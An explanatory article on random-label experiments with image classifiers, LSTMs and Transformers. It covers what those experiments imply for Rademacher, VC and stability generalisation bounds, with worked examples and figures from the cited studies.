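# Fitting random labels with Transformers and LSTMs: memorisation capacity and the limits of generalisation bounds

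## What a generalisation bound is, and what fitting random labels tests

In a random-label experiment, researchers replace every label in a real dataset with one drawn at random, then train a neural network in the usual way, keeping the new labels fixed throughout. The inputs carry no information about these labels, yet networks fit them almost perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found this for image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found it for LSTMs and Transformers, two kinds of network that process text, on film reviews.

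The finding matters to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when good performance on training examples carries over to new ones. The classical answer is that it carries over when the learning method has only a limited set of functions to choose from. Accuracy on random labels is close to a direct measure of how limited that set is.

### Training error, true error and two text classifiers

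The simplest case is binary classification. An input $x$, such as a sentence from a film review, has a label $y$, which is $+1$ for positive or $-1$ for negative. A classifier $h$ is a function that assigns one of these labels to any input. Training uses a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples. The theory assumes that all examples, whether in $S$ or seen later, come independently from the same unknown distribution.

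The *training error* of a classifier is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong. Computing the true error exactly requires knowing that distribution, so researchers estimate it on test examples kept out of training. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error, so a classifier with a training error of 3% and a true error of 15% has a gap of 12 percentage points. When the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has a true error of 50%, so a network that fits the training labels perfectly has a gap of 50 percentage points.

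An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time. It turns each word into a vector of numbers and combines that vector with a running memory. Learned multipliers called gates control how much of the old memory is kept and how much of the new word is added. A final layer typically converts the network's state after the last word into a score for each label. A Transformer processes all the words together. In each layer, a step called attention updates every word's vector with a weighted average of information from the whole sentence, and the weights in that average depend on the vectors themselves. Bhattamishra and colleagues add an extra marker to the sentence and classify the sentence from the output vector at that marker. In both architectures, training adjusts the network's weights little by little to reduce the error on the sample. Each setting of the network's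 weights gives one classifier, and the set of all such classifiers is the *hypothesis class* $H$.

### Bounds that hold for a whole class

The gap is easy to bound for a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, because its training error is an average of independent trials, like an opinion poll. With 10,000 examples, the true error exceeds the training error by more than about 1.2 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

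This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because training uses the sample to choose the classifier. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training example with its label and labels everything else "positive". Its training error is zero, but that can't be used to predict its error on new examples.

The classical remedy is to require a sample that is representative for every function in the class at once. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definition. A class $H$ has the *uniform convergence* property if, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size large enough that, whatever the distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, training error and true error differ by at most $\epsilon$ simultaneously for every function in $H$. The guarantee then covers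 whichever function in $H$ training produces, however that function was found.

Whether uniform convergence holds depends on how flexible the class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of $n$ inputs if it contains a function for each of the $2^n$ ways of labelling them. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives small examples. Classifiers that label one interval of the number line positive and the rest negative can label any two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points in a row plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. For binary classification, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

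For a class with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the allowance for choosing from the class is at most $\sqrt{2d\ln(en/d)/n}$. Lines in the plane have $d = 3$, so with 10,000 examples this limit is small, about 0.07.

VC dimension takes no account of the particular inputs in the sample. *Rademacher complexity* does. Its empirical version, on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

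where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of everything else. In words: label the inputs by coin flips, find the function in the class that agrees with those flips best, record the correlation, and average over all possible flips. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ the result lies between 0 and 1. A class with only one function scores 0. A class that shatters the sample scores 1.

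The standard bound for such classifiers, as Mohri states it, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\text{true error}(h)\le\text{training error}(h)+\mathfrak R_n(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak R_n(H)$ is the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples of size $n$. Someone with only one sample can use the empirical version instead, which increases the last term to $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. The last term of the displayed bound is the same 1.2 points as in the opinion-poll case, so the Rademacher complexity is exactly the amount the bound adds because $h$ was chosen after seeing the data.

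Coin flips appear in a theorem about data with real labels because the proof uses them to compare two samples. Schapire and Liu (2018) derive the bound in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes on theoretical machine learning. They start from the largest amount by which true error exceeds training error for any classifier in the class. Changing one training example changes this quantity by at most $1/n$, so it stays close to its average. They then replace the true error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, which cannot lower the average. Next they pair off the examples of the two samples and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. The swaps don't change the average, because both samples come from the same distribution, but they put a random sign in front of every term. Splitting the resulting sum into its two halves shows that the average is at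 most twice the Rademacher complexity of the error functions, which equal 1 where a classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right.

The error of $h$ on an example $(x,y)$ equals $(1-y\,h(x))/2$. The half cancels the factor of two, leaving $-y_i\sigma_i h(x_i)$ inside the sum. Since $\sigma_i$ is a fair coin flip, $-y_i\sigma_i$ is also a fair coin flip, whatever the value of $y_i$. So for given inputs, the complexity term is the same whether the labels are careful human judgements or noise.

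### Reading the complexity off a training run

Suppose a network $h$ trained on random binary labels $\sigma_i$ reaches training accuracy $a$. The product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ where the network matches the label and $-1$ where it does not, so its average over the training set is $a-(1-a)=2a-1$. This is the correlation in the formula for Rademacher complexity, computed for the one function that training found. The best function in the class has at least this correlation, so $2a-1$ estimates a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity.

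Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same substitution of ordinary training for the search over the whole class, because nobody can carry out that search exactly for modern networks. The formula also averages over all possible coin flips, whereas an experiment typically uses one draw or a few. This difference matters little, because flipping one label changes the best achievable correlation by at most $2/n$. With 10,000 examples, the chance that a single draw lands more than 0.05 from the average is below one in 100,000.

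A network that reaches only 55% accuracy on random labels has a correlation of $2(0.55)-1=0.10$ with them. Suppose the complexity of its class is also about 0.10, and the network has a training error of 5% on 10,000 examples with real labels. At 95% confidence, the empirical version of the bound then gives a true error of at most $0.05+0.10+0.04=0.19$. This is a useful guarantee, since guessing would give 0.50.

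Now let the accuracy on random labels be 99%. The correlation is 0.98, and even with zero training error on the real labels the bound comes to about $0+0.98+0.04=1.02$. No error rate can exceed 1, so every classifier meets this limit, including one that is always wrong. Such a bound is *vacuous*. (The crossover comes well before 99%. At this sample size, once accuracy on random labels passes roughly 73%, the limit is no better than a coin flip.)

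A good fit to random labels is strong evidence that the complexity is high, because it shows that the class contains a function that fits them, but a poor fit is only weak evidence that the complexity is low, because training may have failed to find such a function. Treating the 0.19 as a guarantee therefore requires a separate proof that the complexity is small.

A near-perfect fit to random labels also means that VC dimension can't give a useful bound. The VC allowance is an upper limit on the Rademacher complexity, so if the complexity is 0.98, the allowance must be at least 0.98. Solving for $d$ then gives a VC dimension of at least about 17% of the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their image classifiers and note that, although their datasets have more than two classes, the same observations hold for related binary problems.

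### What a network can represent, reach and favour

Discussions of "capacity" often run together three properties of a network that the random-label experiment bears on very differently.

An architecture can *represent* any function that some setting of its weights produces, even if no training run would find that setting. The number of weights is a poor guide to how many functions an architecture can represent or how complex they are as a class. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$, used to separate positive from negative points on a line, have a single adjustable number $\alpha$ and infinite VC dimension. For networks, counting the possible weight settings gives a bound too large to be useful. Schapire and Liu state that a class of $|H|$ functions has empirical Rademacher complexity at most $\sqrt{2\ln|H|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each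 has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so with 10,000 examples the formula gives a bound of about 67, although the complexity cannot exceed 1.

That number is only an upper limit, though, and the real complexity could still have been 0.05. It was therefore reasonable to hope, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, that natural data and the usual training algorithm might together keep a network away from most of what it could represent. A network's *effective capacity* is the range of labellings that the architecture fits when trained by its usual algorithm. If the effective capacity were small, the classical explanation would still hold when applied to the class of functions that training can reach.

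The experiment tests precisely this hope, because it uses the usual algorithm on the usual inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues put the inference as follows. If the reachable class were simple, its generalisation gap would be small, and since random labels force the true error up, the training error would have to go up with it. It does not. The function that fits the random labels is by construction one that training reaches, so shrinking the class to the reachable functions leaves its complexity near 1. (One could shrink the class further, to the functions that training reaches on *real* labels. Fitting random labels is no evidence about how large that smaller class is.)

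The inductive bias of a training procedure determines which function it returns when many would fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an example without a neural network. It fits a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ and penalises the coefficient of each successive power twice as heavily as the one before. This procedure can overfit pure noise, using the high powers to pass through every point, but it tends not to overfit data with a simple pattern, where it relies on the low powers and describes the pattern reasonably well.

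Accuracy on random labels does not measure this difference. When labels are assigned by coin flip, every function that fits them has the same 50% error on new examples, so no inductive bias can improve generalisation. Two architectures can both reach 99% accuracy on random labels and still learn quite different functions when the data has a pattern. Bhattamishra and colleagues report such differences between LSTMs and Transformers.

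### Why a vacuous bound is still true

The Rademacher bound is a theorem, so the experiment cannot refute it. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A bound can be correct but uninformative. For example, "the true error is at most 1.02" is correct for every network because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

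The bound has to be loose to be correct. If a theorem that depends only on the inputs and the functions training can reach limited the gap to 0.2 for a network of this kind, it would also have to hold for the same inputs with coin-flip labels. But with those labels, training error is near 0 and true error is 0.5, so the gap is about 0.5 and the theorem would be false. Any valid bound that doesn't depend on the labels must hold for the worst labels, so for these networks it must be at least about 0.5. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the point more generally: if noise keeps even the best possible classifier from getting below an error of $q$, then a classifier with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$, however much data there is.

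A vacuous bound does not mean that the true error is high. An upper limit of 1.02 is compatible with a true error of 0.50 or 0.05. The classical intuition that a very flexible class will overfit goes beyond what the theorems prove. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a guarantee over all distributions requires a simple class, but a method can generalise well on the distributions it is applied to without such a guarantee.

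Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results rule out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations of why large networks generalise. There is little to dispute here, because a term that takes the same value for real and random labels cannot account for a difference between them. The disagreement is over how much more of the theory the results rule out. Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because older bounds already existed that penalise each function according to how much weight a prior fixed before training gives it, rather than penalising the size of the whole class. Under such a bound, a network that fits real labels with a simple function gets a small penalty, even if it could have fitted noise with a complicated one. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects good generalisation to the simplicity of an individual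 function in the way that the classical theorems connect it to the simplicity of a class, so calling the returned function "simple" leaves its success unexplained.

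## Image classifiers trained on random labels

Statisticians use randomisation tests to find out whether a result depends on a real relationship in the data. They scramble the data to remove the relationship, repeat the analysis, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to standard image classifiers, training them on correct and random labels with the same optimiser and settings. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a reprint with a short survey of later work, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) present the comparison as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation, which must differ between correct and random labels.

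### The networks and six versions of the data

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained two multilayer perceptrons and reduced versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A multilayer perceptron connects each unit to every unit in the previous layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Each network has between 1.2 and 1.75 million weights, or at least 24 per training image.

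The training method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each small adjustment of the weights on the error for one small batch of examples. The data came in six versions:

- *True labels*: the original dataset.
- *Partly corrupted labels*: each image, with probability $p$, gets a class drawn uniformly at random in place of its label.
- *Random labels*: every image gets a random class.
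- *Shuffled pixels*: one random reordering of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
- *Random pixels*: a different random reordering for each image.
- *Gaussian*: noise in place of each image, with the same mean and variance as the original data.

A randomly drawn label is sometimes correct, so with ten classes a corruption level of $p$ makes about $0.9p$ of the labels wrong. Shuffling the pixels keeps all the information in a photograph but arranges it in a way that doesn't suit convolutional filters. Gaussian images contain no information about the label.

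### How well the networks fit

All the networks in the table reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The figures are percentages from runs without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
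| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Networks also reached zero training error when the images themselves were noise.

The random-label columns are nearly constant down the table, while test accuracy on true labels varies by 35 points. Fitting noise is something all these networks can do, and how well they do it is no guide to which of them generalises. (Zhang and colleagues write that all their models generalise very well without regularisation. That is fair for Inception, but the perceptrons have a generalisation gap of nearly 50 points on the true labels.)

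The larger test used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and a full-size network called Inception V3. When trained on random labels, the network gave its highest score to the assigned class for 95.20% of the training images, a measure called top-1 accuracy. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they thought some tuning would probably have raised training accuracy to 100%.

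When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the error took longer to start falling than with the true labels, but then it fell quickly under the same learning-rate schedule. In the reprint's graph, the slowdown is at most about four times. Training stays easy even when there is nothing to generalise, so the reason these networks are easy to train can't also be the reason they generalise.

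Networks began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than they began to fit random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because two photographs of dogs resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels, whereas two images of noise are far apart.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how many times each image had to be shown to a network before training accuracy reached 95%. This number fell as the training set grew. From a fitted curve, they estimate that it levels off at about 10 with true labels, 35 with random labels and 29 with random pixels.

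The fall is strange for random labels, since one image's label carries no information about another's. If a network memorised by keeping a separate entry for each image, adding unrelated images shouldn't make any single image quicker to learn. Attri and Guth have not found the mechanism, and the effect depends on the training settings. With random pixels, it disappeared at the larger dataset sizes when they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data.

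They also trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images but were confident and conflicting on new ones. When networks were trained on true labels, their predictions mostly matched on new images as well. The repeated runs are also useful because Zhang and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 curves without error bars.

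### Partly corrupted labels

Zhang and colleagues raised the corruption level $p$ in steps from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level. Training took longer as $p$ rose, and test error climbed steadily until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, at $p=1$.

At intermediate levels of corruption, a single network reproduces every wrong label in its training set and still classifies new photographs better than chance. If networks stopped learning the real pattern as soon as they had wrong labels to memorise, error on new photographs would jump to 90% at a low level of corruption instead of climbing steadily.

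In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) computed the last-layer gradient for each training example, which is the direction in which that example pushes the weights, and estimated how many independent directions these gradients span. The estimate peaked at about 29 with clean labels and about 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. It fell again once the network had fitted the corrupted labels. Corruption may slow training partly because many wrong labels need their own adjustments to the weights, whereas correctly labelled images push the weights in shared directions.

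The same behaviour occurs outside neural networks. Wilson repeats the partial-corruption experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, which predicts a label from an image's similarity to the training images. The Gaussian process also fits all the altered labels, and its test accuracy declines gradually as their number grows.

### What regularisation does and doesn't do

Most of these runs did not use regularisation, the general term for additions to training that discourage overfitting. The networks people use in practice are trained with it, so they may be less flexible than these results suggest.

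Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as cropped, flipped or slightly rotated ones.

Regularisation improved test accuracy on true labels, though often only slightly. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone raised Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, and random cropping alone raised it to 89.31%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3's accuracy was 59.80% with no regularisation, 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 77.84% with all three regularisers. Even the unregularised network was about 600 times more accurate than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture mattered far more than any regulariser. Inception beat the three-layer perceptron by 33 points when neither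 was regularised.

Early stopping and batch normalisation can both act as regularisers without being designed for it. Stopping early could have raised the unregularised ImageNet network's test accuracy by about 3 points, since it peaked at 63.16% before declining, but there was no such gain on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network for each batch, raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 4 points.

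Regularisation mostly failed to prevent networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the three-layer perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one-layer perceptron reached 99.21%. Inception also reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, although Zhang and colleagues changed a decay setting and trained for longer in these two runs. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay reached 91.18%.

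AlexNet was the exception, failing to converge on random labels when weight decay was on. Weight decay may have left the network unable to represent the random labels, or the optimiser may just have got stuck at those settings. Either way, the same weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy on true labels only from 76.07% to 77.36%, so the ability to fit random labels can't have harmed generalisation much.

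Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error, because Inception generalises well without it and a regularised network can still fit random labels, with a generalisation gap of about 90 points.

"Not sufficient" is a finding about common regularisers at ordinary settings. A large enough weight penalty would stop any network from fitting random labels, because it forces the output towards a constant. Regularisation can also still be useful, as the 18-point gain on ImageNet shows.

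Regularisers can still reduce memorisation. Becker and colleagues trained a network on the real labels of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and attached an extra output layer that tried to predict random labels from the network's internal features. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which softens the target labels) each lowered the extra layer's accuracy. They then built a regulariser that penalises the network whenever the extra layer succeeds, which reduced that layer's accuracy to chance. Suppressing memorisation this way did not reliably improve generalisation. It raised test accuracy by 1.5 points for a vision Transformer on ImageNet but lowered it for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100.

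### Why $2n+d$ weights are enough

Zhang and colleagues also prove that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any $n$ distinct inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any $n$ target values. The network is

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\,0).$$

The function $\max(z,0)$, known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. All the hidden units share the same $d$ weights, which form the vector $a$. There are also $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$.

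The first step of the proof is to choose $a$ so that the numbers $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$ are all different, where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the inputs. Almost any $a$ works, because two inputs give the same number only if $a$ is perpendicular to their difference.

Next, we number the inputs from left to right and place one threshold just before each, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. Hidden unit $j$ outputs zero for every input to the left of its threshold. The first input activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on.

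This leaves a triangular system of $n$ equations for the $n$ output weights. The first equation contains only $w_1$, the second only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on. Equation $i$ adds one new weight, $w_i$, multiplied by the positive number $x_i-b_i$, so one can solve the equations in order for any targets.

Take three inputs in the plane, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,4)$, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. With $a=(1,1)$ they land at 1, 3 and 5, and the thresholds can be 0, 2 and 4. The equations are

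$$\begin{aligned} w_1&=1\\ 3w_1+w_2&=-1\\ 5w_1+3w_2+w_3&=1\end{aligned}$$

and the solution is $w_1=1$, $w_2=-4$, $w_3=8$. If the third label were $-1$ instead, only the last weight would change, to 6. The network has $2\times3+2=8$ weights in total.

For CIFAR-10, where the networks received crops of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, $d$ is 2,352 and $2n+d$ comes to 102,352. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many. The output $c(x)$ can be any real number, so it can encode ten classes as easily as two. (The construction needs a very wide layer, but Zhang and colleagues show that a network with $k$ layers can do the same with a width proportional to $n/k$.)

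The theorem is about what a network can represent. The proof finds the weights by solving equations directly, and it does not guarantee that SGD would find them or that Inception, with its convolutional filters, can reproduce this construction. The training runs show that SGD can fit Inception to random labels.

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, gave Zhang and colleagues a best-paper award in 2017, and its meta-review called the work groundbreaking, but the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich found the results "completely unsurprising". Dietterich has a point about representation, since a model with far more parameters than examples can often fit any labels. It was less obvious that ordinary training, with settings chosen for real labels, would find such a fit within a few times the usual number of steps.

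### Linear models and the smallest solution

The training algorithm may determine which solution a network reaches if many settings of the weights fit the training data and the regularisers don't select among them. Zhang and colleagues examine this idea in linear models, where they can work out exactly which solution SGD reaches.

A linear model predicts $\langle w,x\rangle$, so it fits the training data exactly when $Xw=y$, where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs. If there are more features than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, this equation has infinitely many solutions for any labels $y$. The curvature of the training loss is the same at all of them, so it can't be used to choose between them, although some researchers use it to judge the quality of a solution.

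When many weight vectors $w$ fit the training data exactly, SGD started from zero can reach only one of them. Each update adds a multiple of one training input to $w$, so $w$ is always a weighted sum of training inputs, $w=X^\top\alpha$. Substituting this into $Xw=y$ gives $XX^\top\alpha=y$, which has exactly one solution. The resulting $w$ is also the shortest vector that fits the data. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a vector perpendicular to every training input, which adds length without changing any training prediction.

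For instance, if a linear model has a single training input $(1,1)$ with target 2, the weight vectors $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both fit. SGD started from zero can only move along $(1,1)$, so it ends at the weights $(1,1)$, which have length 1.41, compared with 2 for $(2,0)$.

Such solutions can generalise well. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a Gaussian kernel, which amounts to a linear model on a much larger set of features. The solution fitted the training labels exactly and had a test error of 1.2%, which regularisation did not improve. On CIFAR-10, the same method had a test error of 46% with raw pixels and 17% with features from a convolutional network with random filters.

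A solution with a smaller norm (the length of $w$) does not always generalise better. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, which picks out local strokes and edges, test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to about 390.

This is evidence against using the norm to compare models with different features, but the norm may still matter when the features stay the same. Zhang and colleagues report that deliberately producing a bad solution, by forcing the model to fit random labels on the test images as well, gives a norm much larger than the minimum. SGD's preference for small-norm solutions may well explain why it avoids such fits, but it doesn't explain why some features work so much better than others.

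### Which bounds the experiment rules out

Zhang and colleagues extend their argument against Rademacher complexity and VC dimension to *uniform stability*, which is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if, for every training set, replacing one example changes the loss on any example by at most $\beta$. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$.

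The stability bound $\beta$ must hold for every possible training set, including those with random labels. A network trained on a randomly labelled copy of CIFAR-10 gives each training image its assigned label almost every time. If another example had replaced one of those images in training, the network would predict the missing image's assigned label only about 10% of the time. With loss measured as the error rate, $\beta$ must therefore be at least about 0.9, and because it covers every training set, it has the same value when the labels are correct. An earlier theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer guarantees stability for SGD, but Zhang and colleagues note that it allows only a very few passes over the data in networks like these.

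Weaker definitions of stability take the actual data into account. The weakest is equivalent to a small generalisation gap, so every network with a small gap meets it, but proving that a network meets it is as hard as proving that the gap is small.

A generalisation bound that depends on neither the labels nor the trained network has the same value for true and random labels, so it must be at least as large as the gap between training and test accuracy with random labels. For Inception on CIFAR-10, that gap was about 90 points, compared with only about 14 points on the true labels.

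The argument does not apply to a bound that depends on the labels or on the trained network, since such a bound can be large for the run on random labels and small for the run on true labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple. They were judging the research of the time, and their experiment could not show that no such measure exists. Wilson finds one in older bounds based on a prior, and complains that even the 2021 reprint has only one sentence on PAC-Bayes, the main family of these bounds.

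Wilson's evidence includes the Gaussian process from the partial-corruption experiment. Its marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before seeing them, falls as the share of altered labels rises. Marginal likelihood corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound, so that bound is lower for real labels than for random ones, unlike bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. This is only a minimum requirement for a useful bound, because a bound can be lower for real labels and still be too high to guarantee anything.

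## Transformers and LSTMs trained on randomly labelled film reviews

In a short appendix to their paper on Boolean functions, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that Transformers and LSTMs could both fit random labels on phrases from film reviews. Text could have been harder to memorise than images, because these phrases share most of their vocabulary and often differ by only a word or two. An LSTM also has to pass each phrase through a memory of fixed size.

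### The phrases and their coin-flip labels

The data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. A parser split each sentence into nested phrases based on its grammar. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, this produced 215,154 distinct phrases, and three people judged the sentiment of each.

Because of the nesting, many entries are nearly identical. For example, the treebank labels a sentence beginning "The Rock is destined to be" as positive, and it has a separate entry, also labelled positive, for the same sentence without "The Rock".

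Bhattamishra and colleagues used the version of SST in GLUE, a collection of standard tests for language models. This version leaves out neutral phrases. In the appendix on random labels, they say its training set has approximately 65,000 phrases, and elsewhere they give the exact figure of 67,349. They randomly labelled each phrase $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and did not change its wording.

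The Transformer and the LSTM both fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Training took significantly longer than with the true labels, which both networks fitted in a few epochs (passes through the training set).

### Details missing from the experiment

Bhattamishra and colleagues present the result as training curves. They give no table of final accuracies and do not quantify the slowdown. They also did not vary network size or the amount of regularisation.

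The paper also doesn't give the settings for these runs. In its sentiment experiments with true labels, the networks had one or two layers, a width of 128 or 256, and a dropout rate of 0.2. If the random-label networks were similar, they had more than enough weights to memorise the labels. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022), a study of recurrent networks, counts 17,404 different words in a binary version of SST. At a width of 128, the word vectors alone would have about 2.2 million weights, or 33 per phrase.

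Even a published slowdown would depend on how researchers scored training accuracy. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) includes runs in which small Transformers, all with a dropout rate of 0.2, learned random labels. The networks took two to fourteen times as many epochs to reach 99% training accuracy when it was scored during training with dropout on as when it was scored after each epoch with dropout off. The difference was largest for narrow networks.

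Those runs also used weight decay, so a Transformer can reach 99% on random labels with two common regularisers. The data came from research on modular arithmetic, though, so the same settings may not work on film reviews.

### Whether repeated phrases limit the accuracy

A classifier always gives the same phrase the same label. If a phrase appears twice in the training set and a separate coin flip decides each copy's label, the two labels differ half the time, and the classifier must then get one of them wrong. Each such pair therefore causes half an error on average.

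The same reasoning covers phrases with more copies. A phrase that appears $m$ times costs at most $(m-1)/2$ errors on average. For a training set of $N$ entries with $U$ distinct phrases, the best achievable accuracy is therefore, on average, at least

$$1-\frac{N-U}{2N}.$$

*Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* takes 98,794 positive and negative training phrases from the original treebank's parse trees, while Potts (2022), in a Stanford course notebook, counts 77,616 distinct ones. If both counts cover the same phrases, about 21,000 entries are repeats. Coin-flip labels could give copies of the same phrase different labels, so the best possible accuracy would be between 89% and 92%, depending on how the repeats are spread among the phrases.

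The GLUE version has only 67,349 entries, fewer than the number of distinct phrases in Potts's count, so it can't be the full list with its repeats. Its size doesn't prove that every entry is unique. But even 2,000 leftover repeats would lower the best possible accuracy by at most about 1.5 points, and a near-perfect fit is itself evidence that there are few of them. (Preprocessing can create more. If a program replaces every rare word with the same "unknown" marker, phrases that differ only in a rare word become identical.)

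### What follows for bounds on sentiment classifiers

If the networks reached 99% accuracy on the random labels, the $2a-1$ estimate puts the Rademacher complexity at 0.98 or more. With 67,349 examples and 95% confidence, the bound would then guarantee only that a sentiment classifier with zero training error on the true labels has at most 99.6% error on new examples, which is useless.

The missing accuracy figure hardly affects this conclusion, because any accuracy above about 74% would make the limit no better than chance. VC bounds also fail, as they do for the image classifiers, so neither kind of bound can help explain why one sentiment classifier generalises better than another.

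A second problem with applying these theorems to SST would remain even if the complexity were small. The theorems require independent examples from one distribution, and phrases cut from the same sentence aren't independent. The training and validation examples also differ in kind. GLUE's validation set has 872 examples, which matches the 444 positive and 428 negative full sentences that Potts counts in the development set. Potts counts only 6,920 positive or negative full sentences in the training data, so roughly nine in ten of GLUE's training examples must be fragments.

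The $2a-1$ estimate survives this problem, because it treats the phrases as fixed. Only the coin flips have to be independent.

### Why random labels take longer to fit

Bhattamishra and colleagues connect the slower training to *sensitivity*. For a function on bit strings, sensitivity is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. For text, they instead measure how often the predicted label changes when they replace one word of a phrase with a random word from the vocabulary, making ten replacements at each position.

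Real sentiment labels tend to have low sensitivity, because a few words often determine whether a phrase is positive. In "a dull film about a family in Ohio", most replacements for "Ohio" would not change the sentiment. Bhattamishra and colleagues remark that random labelling would raise the sensitivity of a dataset like SST to around 1/2.

Two phrases that differ by one word get their labels from separate coin flips, so their labels disagree with probability 1/2. Across $M$ such pairs, the share that disagree has an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt M)$, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 pairs. This holds even when pairs share a phrase, because learning that A and B disagree does not change the odds that A and C disagree.

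A network that fits the random labels need not share their sensitivity of 1/2. Replacing a word in an SST phrase usually produces a string that isn't in the dataset, so no label constrains the network's output there. A function would have a sensitivity of 1/2 if the label of every possible string were set by a coin flip, but the network fits only 67,349 labels, which cover a small fraction of those strings.

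Still, fitting random labels forces some sharp changes in the network's output. The sentence about The Rock and its shortened copy get opposite labels half the time, and the network then has to separate them using two words that have little to do with sentiment.

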